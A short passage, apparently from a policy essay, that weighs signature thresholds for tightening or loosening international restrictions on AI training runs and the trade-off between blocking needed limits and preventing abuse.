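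The drawback is that a needed restriction fails 67% of the time in the illustration. Two governments could block a limit while their companies finished the runs it was meant to stop. This may be tolerable if the first ruleset is already strict and most later decisions are about relaxing it, as in the permissive ratchet that Aarne and Petrie describe.

Requiring six signatures to tighten restrictions protects against unfair ones, so the threshold for loosening doesn't need to be as low as three. Loosening them with only three signatures lets an allied bloc free its own training runs, which would make other states less willing to accept the cap at all. A group worried mainly about abuse could require six signatures to tighten and five to loosen, and add a baseline ruleset that keeps ordinary services running whatever the key holders decide.
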